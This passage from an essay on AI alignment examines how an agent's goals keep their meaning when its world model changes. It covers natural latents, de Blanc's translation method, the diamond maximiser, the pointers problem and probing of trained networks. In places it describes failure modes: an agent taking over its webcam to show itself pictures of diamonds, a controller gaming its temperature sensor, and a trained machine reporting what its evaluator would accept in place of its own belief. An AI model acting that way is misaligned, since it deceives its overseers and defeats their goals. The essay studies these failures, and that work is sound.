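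This is probably the best philosophical support for Tegmark's preference for physical vocabulary. If Lewis is right, a word like "charge" refers to charge partly because charge is a fundamental property, and the engineer with the electroscope can expect her term to mean charge rather than potential, which takes a longer definition. But mass is the first property on Lewis's list, and he accepted Field's argument that Newton's word "mass" referred equally to two quantities. He described this as a moderate indeterminacy that sensible realists should tolerate. Temperature is not a fundamental property, and Boltzmann's and Gibbs's versions of it have definitions of about the same length, so eligibility gives little reason to prefer either.

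Eligible properties may not be enough to rule out even Putnam's more extreme interpretations. Sud proves that if a language has certain limits on what it can express, appealing to eligible properties still leaves the word "something" radically indeterminate. With a slightly stronger assumption, the predicates become indeterminate again as well. Sud concludes that anyone who accepts Lewis's answer should also accept that some meanings for logical words are more natural than others.

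Lewis's proposal has a more practical limitation. An engineer looking at the variables in a machine's world model has no instrument that measures eligibility.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell begin *Natural Latents* (2025) with Quine's observation that models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions. They then ask when one agent can be certain that another agent's variables contain the information in its own, which is a narrower question than Quine's and has a mathematical answer.

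Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, both predict two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assign the same probability to every combination of values. But each agent explains the connection between the parts with its own latent variable, a quantity it infers rather than observes. Call these $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ can have two properties that matter here.

Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

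$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

The first 500 rolls of a die help us predict the next 500, but only if we don't already know how the die is weighted. The two sets of rolls are therefore related only through the weighting.

Redundancy means that we can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle reveals the bicycle's colour, so the colour is redundant across patches. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it is redundant in this way and the parts of the data are independent given its value. The weighting of a die comes close, since each set of 500 rolls gives a good estimate of it.

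Their main result depends on the simpler result that any variable that mediates determines every variable that is redundant. Suppose that $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant. Once we know $\Lambda$, the parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so anything computed from $X_1$ is independent of anything computed from $X_2$. But $\Lambda'$ can be computed from either part, with the same result, so given $\Lambda$ it must be independent of itself. A variable is independent of itself only if it has a single fixed value, so for each value of $\Lambda$, $\Lambda'$ can take only one value.

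Now assume that both agents' latents mediate. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" holds because Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if", Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, which mediates because nothing about $X_1$ remains uncertain once it is known. He could also use $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which is what redundancy means.

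The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not the reverse, because Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. If the designer is Alice, her goal mentions $\Lambda_A$, and the machine is Bob, this is the direction she needs. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. Relabelling or shuffling all of Bob's values, as Quine's proxy functions would, doesn't matter because the theorem guarantees that some function undoes the shuffling.

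### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also give an approximate version. They measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{red}$, the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains when the mediator is known is at most

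$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \leq \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

In one worked example, someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Before the tosses, every degree of bias is equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because they are independent once the bias is known. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

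Nearly all of the 0.058 bits comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. For these coins, knowing the majority in one batch barely helps predict the majority in the other. A small average error can therefore include almost total failure in rare cases, and an agent pursuing a goal may have a reason to seek out such cases.

### The temperature of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, divided into chunks that each contain many particles. Every chunk has the same temperature, so we can learn it from any one of them, which makes temperature redundant across the chunks. The particles move chaotically, so the detailed states of two chunks that are not too close together are independent once we know the temperature. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the chunks.

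How precisely a chunk reveals the temperature depends on how many particles it has. A chunk of $N$ particles has $3N$ degrees of freedom. The kinetic energy in each is independent of the rest, with a mean of $\frac{1}{2}kT$ and a standard deviation of $kT/\sqrt{2}$. The total therefore has a mean of $\frac{3}{2}NkT$ and a standard deviation of $kT\sqrt{3N/2}$. If we estimate the temperature from the total energy, the typical relative error is the ratio of the two:

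$$\frac{\sigma_T}{T} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{3N}}$$

The table shows what this means for a gas at 20 °C, which is 293 K.

| Particles in the chunk | Relative error | Error in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | one third | 98 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| 6 million | 0.03% | 0.1 |
| $10^{20}$ | about $10^{-10}$ | 0.00000002 |

The exact temperature of a gas is not redundant, because it cannot be calculated perfectly from any one chunk of the gas. The natural latent is a rounded temperature. Four cubic centimetres of room air contain about $10^{20}$ molecules. Temperatures estimated from two chunks with that many particles each, rounded to the nearest thousandth of a degree, will disagree only about once in 37,000 times, when the true value is almost exactly on the border between two roundings. Estimates from two chunks of six particles will hardly ever agree, even to the nearest degree.

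For a thermostat in an ordinary room, a world model must contain the temperature in some form if it makes the same predictions about the air as ours and explains why one part of the room is informative about another. This includes models based on physics nobody has thought of yet. In this case, de Blanc's agent could always recover the input to its utility function, at least in principle.

The guarantee disappears for very small systems. Suppose a designer tells a machine to keep a region containing six gas particles at 20 °C. She might mean the temperature of the surrounding gas, in which case the machine can leave the particles alone while their average energy varies by a third in either direction. Or she might mean the average energy of those six particles, in which case the machine must constantly speed them up and slow them down. These instructions are effectively the same for a large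 region but conflict for six particles, so her term has two candidate referents. The problem begins at sizes that engineers work with. A cube of air 0.6 micrometres across contains about six million molecules, and its natural temperature fluctuations are as large as a tolerance of a tenth of a degree.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem tolerates some error elsewhere, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Suppose Alice expects a cable to deliver a perfect copy of a random million-bit message, with a one in $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) chance that the cable is dead and delivers noise. For her, the message is very nearly a natural latent between the two ends of the cable. Bob is certain the cable is dead, so for him the two ends have nothing in common. Fifty bits of evidence would be enough to make Alice take Bob's view seriously,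 but their latents differ by a million bits.

However, the agents only have to agree about the two parts in question, which makes the theorem useful when theories change. Let $X_1$ be how a slow-moving body behaves on a balance on Monday, and $X_2$ how it behaves on Tuesday. Newton's theory and Einstein's make practically the same predictions here, so a relativistic model that explains the connection must contain a number very close to the one that both weighings reveal. But that number is both the body's proper mass and, very nearly, its relativistic mass, and the theorem gives no reason to choose between them. The choice matters at $0.6c$, but Newton's predictions are wrong at that speed, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

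The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. Suppose someone divides the same gas so that $X_1$ is the positions of all the particles and $X_2$ is their velocities. In an ideal gas at equilibrium, ignoring gravity, the positions are completely random at any temperature and give no information about the velocities or the temperature. Temperature is then no longer redundant, so it is no longer a natural latent, even though the gas and the predictions are the same. The theorem assumes a division into parts, which is part of what Quine said nothing objective could settle. Dividing a gas into neighbouring chunks seems obviously more sensible, just as dividing the scene into whole rabbits did to Quine's linguist.

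Finally, the gas must be at equilibrium. If a room is 18 °C at the floor and 23 °C at the ceiling, and the two vary separately through the day, the temperature at the ceiling cannot be inferred from the air at the floor. The lithium fluoride crystal in Purcell and Pound's experiment had two temperatures, a spin temperature and an ordinary one, each uniform across its pieces, so the natural latent over the pieces was the pair of temperatures. A different model of the crystal would have to contain both, and a machine could not use the theorem to determine which of them "keep the crystal below 300 K" referred to.

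Another essay, also called *Natural Latents*, applies the idea to one gas at different times. Chaos soon destroys almost all information about how the particles were moving, but their average energy stays the same, so it is a natural latent between earlier and later states. This holds only while the gas is isolated. A machine that controls the temperature of a gas has to add or remove energy, so the gas is not isolated.

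Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. The heights of parents and their children are related, but no number can be determined exactly from the parent's height alone and also from the child's alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that two variables have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be determined exactly from either one, and the two are independent once that quantity is known. A goal about a quantity that fails this test might still refer to the same thing after the model changes, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

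### Finding the translation and using it

Where the assumptions do hold, the theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it does not specify the function or how hard it is to compute. Bob's latent could be an encrypted record of every particle in $X_1$. This would mediate perfectly well, and the temperature would be a function of it, but nobody could work out the temperature without breaking the encryption. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words go with which latents.

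*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* offers a method for finding a latent when we don't know in advance which one to look for. The method replaces every variable in a model at once with a new random value, chosen according to what the other variables imply about it. Redundant information tends to survive because the other variables still carry it, and the new values together serve as an approximate natural latent. The essay presents this calculation as possible in principle, but it requires the model's probabilities, which are hard to extract from a large neural network. Whether trained networks contain such latents is an empirical question that researchers have studied with planetary motion, among other things.

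A designer who had found the function would still need to make the machine act on it. A machine can have all the information needed to compute the temperature but a goal that doesn't use it. De Blanc's translation method was an attempt to go further and rewrite the goal itself in terms of the new model.

Acting on a natural latent can also destroy the agreement between parts of a system that made it natural. Suppose a designer has confirmed that the air near the door and the air near the window are always at the same temperature, and she defines her goal using the air near the door because the sensor is easier to install there. If the machine then saves energy by warming only that air, the two temperatures will differ. Until then, she had no need to specify which one she meant.

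## Moving a goal from one world model to another

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can guarantee that a new model contains the quantity a designer cares about, but an agent also needs a rule for scoring the new model's states. De Blanc proposed such a rule in his 2011 paper on ontological crises. It applies to models small enough for a person to read in full, so they can inspect the translated goals, including bad translations.

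### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc's world models have a finite number of hidden states and a fixed set of actions and sensor readings. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The designer has written a utility function $U$ on the old states. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each new state $s$ a probability distribution over old states $r$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

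$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\,U(r)$$

He wanted $\phi$ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differed only in their labels, $\phi$ should match each state to its counterpart, and if the models were nearly alike, $\phi$ should come close to doing so.

To find such a map he added a second one, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new (it need not be a true inverse), and asked that each model be able to simulate the other. To simulate the new model with the old one, we translate a new state with $\phi$, apply an action in the old model, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. This should agree with what the new model predicts for that action. The sensor predictions should agree too, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. De Blanc measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution $p$ and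 an approximation $q$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two match, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to things that $p$ makes likely. For matrices he added up the divergences of the columns. The two maps together minimise

$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

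(The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, so their dimensions don't match. The version here follows his description in words.)

### A corridor with one place too many

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four places. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

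De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. In the best of ten runs, $\phi$ mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle place almost equally between the old second place (probability 0.503) and the old third (0.496). The table shows the utility of each new place for his goal and for two others, when success in the old corridor is worth 1 and failure 0.

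| Goal in the old corridor | 1st | 2nd | Middle | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second place | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand in the second or third place | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged. De Blanc allowed that, at a stretch, one might want the agent to stop one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. That would make sense if "the right end" had meant "three steps from the left end". But the agent's sensors show it something at the right end that it sees nowhere else, which rules out this reading.

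The old second place was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, the second place is one step from the left end, and the middle is two steps from the right end. So "the second place" could refer to either, just like the ferry company's speed. The old third place has the same problem in mirror image, so the middle is split between the two old places. The 0.503 reflects this split. It isn't the probability that the middle is really the old second place, because there is no such fact to be uncertain about. Since the corridor is symmetrical, the figure should presumably be exactly one half, with the extra 0.003 left over from the search.

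An agent that maximises $U \circ \phi$ still treats the fraction as an exchange rate. It values two hours in the middle place slightly more than one hour in the second, although its designer never expressed a view on that trade. If she chose the second place because it was two steps from a heater at the right end, the middle place should be worth 1 and the second place 0. The agent would then get the maximum score under $U \circ \phi$ by standing in the second place, which is the wrong one.

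The translation preserves a goal on which the candidates agree. For example, "Stand in the second or third place" gives the middle a utility of 1, apart from rounding, and Field's rule for partially referring terms would also count that goal as met. When the candidates disagree, Field's rule returns no verdict, but $U \circ \phi$ returns an average that does not show the disagreement.

### Limits of the method

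Even in this example, the two models simulate each other poorly, and no search could find maps that make four places imitate five exactly. If the agent steps right from the middle, it arrives in the fourth place. When de Blanc's maps translate in and out of the old model, it gives that result a probability of only 36%, with 50% for the right end and 14% for staying in the middle.

Different runs of the search also settled on different maps, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models. The method assumes that the sensors, the motors and the length of a time step stay the same. It handles only a finite number of states, so it doesn't cover the example that opens de Blanc's paper, an agent that maintains a temperature. He acknowledged most of this, called the method ad hoc and said he wanted to introduce the subject, not settle it.

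Readers on a discussion forum raised further doubts in the thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. If a coin has two heads and we model it as fair, the divergence is one bit. If the coin is fair and we model it as two-headed, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives tails zero probability. The choice is defensible because the divergence is the usual measure of the loss from predicting with the wrong distribution, but it may not be a good measure of how much a change of model matters to a goal.

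The method has a more serious limitation when a goal's terms refer to nothing. The probabilities that $\phi$ assigns for each new state must add up to 1, so every new state maps to some mixture of old ones. If Tegmark's AI used this method after discovering that souls don't exist, it would still calculate a number of saved souls for every state of the brain. The fit between the models would be worse than usual, and a designer might take that as a warning. But the fit is also imperfect in the corridor example, and de Blanc didn't specify how poor it must be before the agent should stop translating.

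### What the maker of a diamond maximiser doesn't know

De Blanc's designer can read both models, but the designer in Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser problem, the earlier test case, cannot. Yudkowsky defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. He measures this time along each atom's own path, as relativity requires. A diamond moving at $0.6c$ accumulates only 0.8 years for each year that passes in the laboratory, so a Newtonian who had written only "time" would have left two possible referents, the atom's time and the laboratory's, much like the physicist who wrote "mass" in 1850.

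*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, distinguishes two things that the programmers may not know. With an unknown substrate, they don't know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but there may be something beneath quarks. With an unknown representation, they know what diamond is but can't find it in the agent's model. Better physics wouldn't solve this second problem, because the programmers' gap in knowledge is about the machine.

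The second problem is most severe in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which would need unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its observations and reward signal from its actions. It gives shorter programs more weight, discards those that predict wrongly, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. One of the successful programs may well contain an atom-by-atom model of the world. But the programmers know only what the program's inputs and outputs mean, and no general rule will extract the amount of diamond from its internal workings.

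### Why the agent cares about diamond outside the simulation

The obvious remedy is to admit only hypotheses in which carbon is easy to find. The Arbital article works through an agent restricted in this way, called AIXI-atomic. The earlier account of this agent gave only the outcome, which follows in five steps.

1. The programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. They let the agent consider only simulated universes of classical atoms. A carbon atom appears as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6.
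2. Simpler universes start with more probability. A fixed rule converts the simulated light that reaches a simulated webcam into a prediction of what the real webcam will show.
3. The agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. Ordinary atomic universes predict these badly and lose probability.
4. Some atomic universes still predict them well, namely those containing an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. They are complicated, but they are the simplest hypotheses left.
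5. The utility function runs on such a universe as it would on any other. It counts carbon in the computer and its surroundings. The diamonds we would recognise are now patterns in the computer's memory, so they count for nothing.

Step 4 needs little evidence. Suppose the computer hypothesis takes 900 more bits to describe than a plain atomic universe, and so starts out $2^{900}$ times less probable. If it correctly predicts a series of yes-or-no results that the plain-universe hypothesis predicts no better than a coin toss, the two hypotheses are equally probable after 900 results. After 920, the computer hypothesis is about a million times more probable.

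Allowing the agent to believe in quarks would not be enough to fix this. Suppose it can consider quantum universes, but its utility function finds no type-6 objects there and returns a constant $c$. If it still gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to atomic universes, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = (1-\varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, \text{atomic}]$$

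The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choice, even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a trillion. The agent therefore chooses actions solely for their results in the unlikely worlds where its goal still makes sense.

### Utility rebinding and carbon-14

Intuitively, an agent that learns nuclear physics should instead conclude that the carbon atoms in its goal were nuclei with six protons all along, and count those. Arbital calls specifying this behaviour utility rebinding and states that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That seems slightly overstated, since de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$ is a candidate, though it works only for toy models.

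Such a formula would have to determine how much a diamond made of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the common carbon-12, counts towards the goal. If the old model described only how atoms bond, a map like de Blanc's would match carbon-14 to carbon, and the diamond would count in full. If the old model also described carbon as permanent, the match would be worse, because half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The result would then depend on which facts the programmers happened to put in the old model, when it ought to depend on what they wanted the diamond for. That purpose would probably be different for a jeweller and for someone building a monument to last a million years.

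Yudkowsky's definition avoids the question by allowing any number of neutrons, but he already knew about neutrons when he wrote it. Arbital suggests separating the formal part of rebinding, such as how to redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind, from judgements about borderline cases. An agent could then rebind to the clear cases by rule and leave the others open.

### Goals defined on percepts

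De Blanc considered and rejected Hutter's approach of defining the goal on percepts. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since generalised AIXI to maximise any continuous function of its whole history of actions and percepts, with or without a reward signal. Roughly, a function is continuous if events far enough in the future change its value by as little as we like. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ gives a value of $1 - 1/t$, and there is no penalty for delay, it is always better to wait one more step.

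The terms of a goal defined over an agent's observations keep their referents when the agent's model of physics changes, but two worlds that produce the same history of observations must get the same utility. According to Arbital, an agent asked for pictures of diamonds would take control of its webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds.

The case against percepts is not quite as simple as that example makes it look, because a function of the history can include an inference about the world. For a goal with a deadline, Wyeth and Hutter's class contains functions such as

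$$u(h) = P(\text{the region stayed at } 20\,^\circ\text{C until the deadline} \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history up to the deadline and $P$ is a model that the designer supplies. The history includes the agent's own actions. If the agent warmed the thermometer with a lamp, and $P$ contains the effect of lamps on thermometers, then the trick would not raise $u$. But $P$ must have a variable for temperature, and it stays fixed while the agent's own beliefs improve. The designer has put her physics inside the utility function, where discoveries can no longer correct it.

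### Finding diamond in a readable model

Arbital's other proposals keep the goal about the world and try to locate its objects. They first restrict the agent to hypotheses with a readable structure, such as networks of variables with arrows showing what influences what over time. These networks can still account for a very wide range of percepts, and a programmer can query them about causes, which she can't do with an arbitrary program. The hope is that the best explanation of the world will already contain diamond as a natural category, say number 803,844 on a list. AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses were very readable, is a warning that readability isn't enough. The truth must also be simple to state in the readable language. Otherwise the agent may use the network to simulate some other program, and the programmer will again be unable to find diamond in it.

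If the programmers could read the agent's model, they could search it for diamond by description. Arbital's example is a search for things made of six smaller things of each of three kinds, joined to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The agent would repeat the search whenever its model changed. This method implements descriptivism about reference and has the same weakness. A carbon atom with six protons, six electrons and six neutrons is carbon-12, so the description unintentionally excludes carbon-14 and also carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon. An atom passes the test only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, so about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would fail.

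The programmers could also search by cause. They would give the agent labelled pictures and tell it that diamond is what causes the ones marked "diamond". The description can then be wrong without doing harm, as in Kripke's account of gold. But the causes of a picture include the lamp, the lens and the jeweller who cut the stone, so this method also has the qua problem. Each search partly corrects the other. Requiring the cause to have a tetrahedral structure excludes the lamp and the jeweller, much as Psillos's added description stopped "phlogiston" from referring to oxygen.

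According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a stranger worry about causes. A sufficiently advanced agent might reason about distant civilisations that could run many simulations of agents like itself. If it couldn't tell whether it was in one, those civilisations could choose what the most probable cause of its pictures would be. This is speculative, but it applies to any goal that relies on the agent's best guess about what causes its percepts.

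Both searches can return several matches. With de Blanc's fractions, the agent would maximise a weighted mixture of them. Arbital recommends that the agent ask the programmers instead, but then it also has to work out what "the programmers" refers to after its model changes.

### The pointers problem

In the diamond examples, the designer writes the goal and the agent changes its model. John Wentworth posed a more general question that covers any two models, including a person's and a machine's. *The Pointers Problem* says that a model $W$ containing a chair is useful only if some function $f$ maps the chair in the model to a chair in reality. The pointers problem is to find $f$. This means finding, for each latent variable in an agent's model, which function of which variables in the world or in another model corresponds to it, if any does.

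The problem matters for goals because people mostly want things to be true of latent variables, not just to believe they are. A museum curator who wants her storeroom kept at 20 °C also wants it at that temperature behind the shelves, where there is no sensor and she will never check. So a machine that makes her estimate come out at 20 °C hasn't necessarily done what she wants. Yet the variable she cares about belongs to her model. If she thinks of heat as caloric fluid and asks for the amount of caloric in the room to stay constant, a machine that adopts her model will repeat her mistakes about heat, while one that keeps its own model will have no caloric variable to hold constant.

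Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are a partial answer, and the storeroom's temperature may be one. Total caloric doesn't correspond to anything in modern physics, so the machine would have to work out why the curator cared about it. If she was worried about the paint cracking, temperature would be a better target.

### Is the difficulty an artefact?

A commenter on the Arbital article objected that the whole difficulty comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to diamond inside it. The commenter thought this approach was obviously a dead end for realistic goals, and almost as obviously one for diamond. A machine that learned what a programmer is from its percepts could repeat that process after its model of physics changed, or its beliefs about what the word refers to might adjust along with its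 other beliefs. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded the same way. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem, but thought this was a strange way to describe it.

Much of this objection seems right. Nobody is going to build AIXI-atomic, and people could still identify water after they learned that it contains hydrogen. But the objection is less convincing as a reason to set the problem aside. Engineers who reward a simulated robot for its forward velocity are still referring to a variable in a fixed model. A machine that learns a term from examples can recover only what the examples determine. If every labelled stone looks the same whether it contains carbon-12 or carbon-14, re-examining the labels with better physics won't show which one the programmers meant.

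A theorem by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), shows that a related difficulty remains when nobody writes the goal by hand. They consider how to train a machine to report its beliefs honestly, assuming that it shares its developers' variables and language, so there is nothing to translate. In their example, a machine reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so they can't directly check its answers about sunshine.

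During training, a machine that gives its own best guess may behave the same as one that gives the answer its evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the machine can learn to predict, every machine that scores as well as possible under all conditions will give the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on behaviour may still produce a machine that gives the evaluator's answer. The result doesn't show how often this happens, and it doesn't cover methods that inspect the machine's internals. But the reference failure it describes involves no hand-written model. If a curator trains a controller by approving whenever her display reads 20 °C, "temperature" in what the controller learns could stand for the state of the air or for whatever satisfies someone watching the display.

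Friedl and colleagues leave mismatched models for later work, and point out that it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the machine's model. If the curator asks how much caloric is in the storeroom, "none" is true but would not help her protect the paintings.

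## Whether trained networks contain the quantities physicists name

A model without a variable for caloric is missing nothing, because caloric does not exist. It would matter more if a network predicted motion accurately but had no variable for force, because people write goals about forces, such as "never press on the glass with more than five newtons".

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and nobody labels them during training. Researchers usually look for a quantity among them with a linear probe. They freeze the network, run it on examples for which they know the true value $y$, and fit a weighted sum of the activations $h$:

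$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

They score the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in $y$ that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide and trained the network to predict which bins a planet would occupy next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

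The team then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further on a new task) to output the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and searched for a short formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not include $r$. When the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies from the most similar known cases, the same search on that method's answers found Newton's law all five times.

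The test was harder than it looks because a planet's path around a much heavier star depends on the star's mass but not on the planet's. Predicting the path requires the planet's acceleration, $Gm_2/r^2$, and gives a network no reason to represent the force. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing two of the forces from each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion. The formula from that network, $F \propto m_1/e^r$, was no better.

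### The inductive bias probe

Failure at one task might show only that the task was a bad choice, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn when several functions fit its data. The probe has four steps.

1. The researcher chooses a world model to test for, which assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
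2. She makes up many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. The orbital test used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. She fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each task.
4. She compares the copies' answers on new inputs. If the network generalises by state, each copy should give the same answer to two inputs in the same state, and the copies should usually give different answers to inputs in different states.

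The orbital network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

A simpler case suggests what a network may rely on instead. The team trained a transformer on sequences of moves along a line of five places, and its top prediction was always a legal move. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored only 0.48 for treating the same place alike and 0.68 for telling different places apart. It was more likely to confuse places where the same moves are legal, which are the three in the middle. (The middle places of de Blanc's corridor also looked alike to his agent.)

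A linear probe can find several quantities in the same activations without showing which of them the network uses to generalise. The inductive bias probe tests this directly. Its result depends only on which inputs share a state, so relabelling the states, as Quine's proxy functions would, does not change it. But somebody has to propose the world model first, and the probe's fine-tuning alters the network under test.

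Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this alteration explains much of the failure. They repeated the orbital experiment and found that fine-tuning discarded the features that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the three formulas that contained masses but no distance. A linear probe on the frozen network gave forces that followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, as in a simulated supernova, where it produced accurate energy readings from networks whose own predictions had failed.

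Both teams may be right, because a network can contain information about force without using it when learning something new. The frozen probe is encouraging for someone who wants to attach a goal to "force", but Vafa's result is a reason to be wary of teaching the goal by fine-tuning on a few examples.

### Tokens, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way Vafa's team had set up the network. Each of the 7,000 bins was a separate token, which the network represents by its own list of numbers. These lists start out random, so two neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than two on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn the map of space from data. Using the network that Vafa's team had released, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about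 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. A goal about distance would have had little in the network to refer to, and the same is true of a goal about force, which depends on distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the network might have stored the map in a form that a linear probe misses, but they showed that other settings produce a map that a linear probe recovers well.

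Using fewer bins helped the network learn the map. In experiments on simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Giving the network continuous coordinates removed the need to learn a map, but small errors built up until the network predicted that the planet would fall into the sun or fly away. The team fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle imperfect inputs.

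Even then, what they found inside the network depended on how many past positions it could use. Newton's laws need only two, because two successive positions give a location and a velocity. With a hundred, a network can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. The table gives the best linear probe for each kind of quantity.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
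|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An $R^2$ of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 32% of the quantity's standard deviation, compared with about 3% for an $R^2$ of 0.999.

So two networks can predict the motion of the same planets while only one has an accurate, ready-made variable that "force" could refer to. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range forecasts, so a designer choosing by forecast accuracy would have picked the network less suited to a goal about force.

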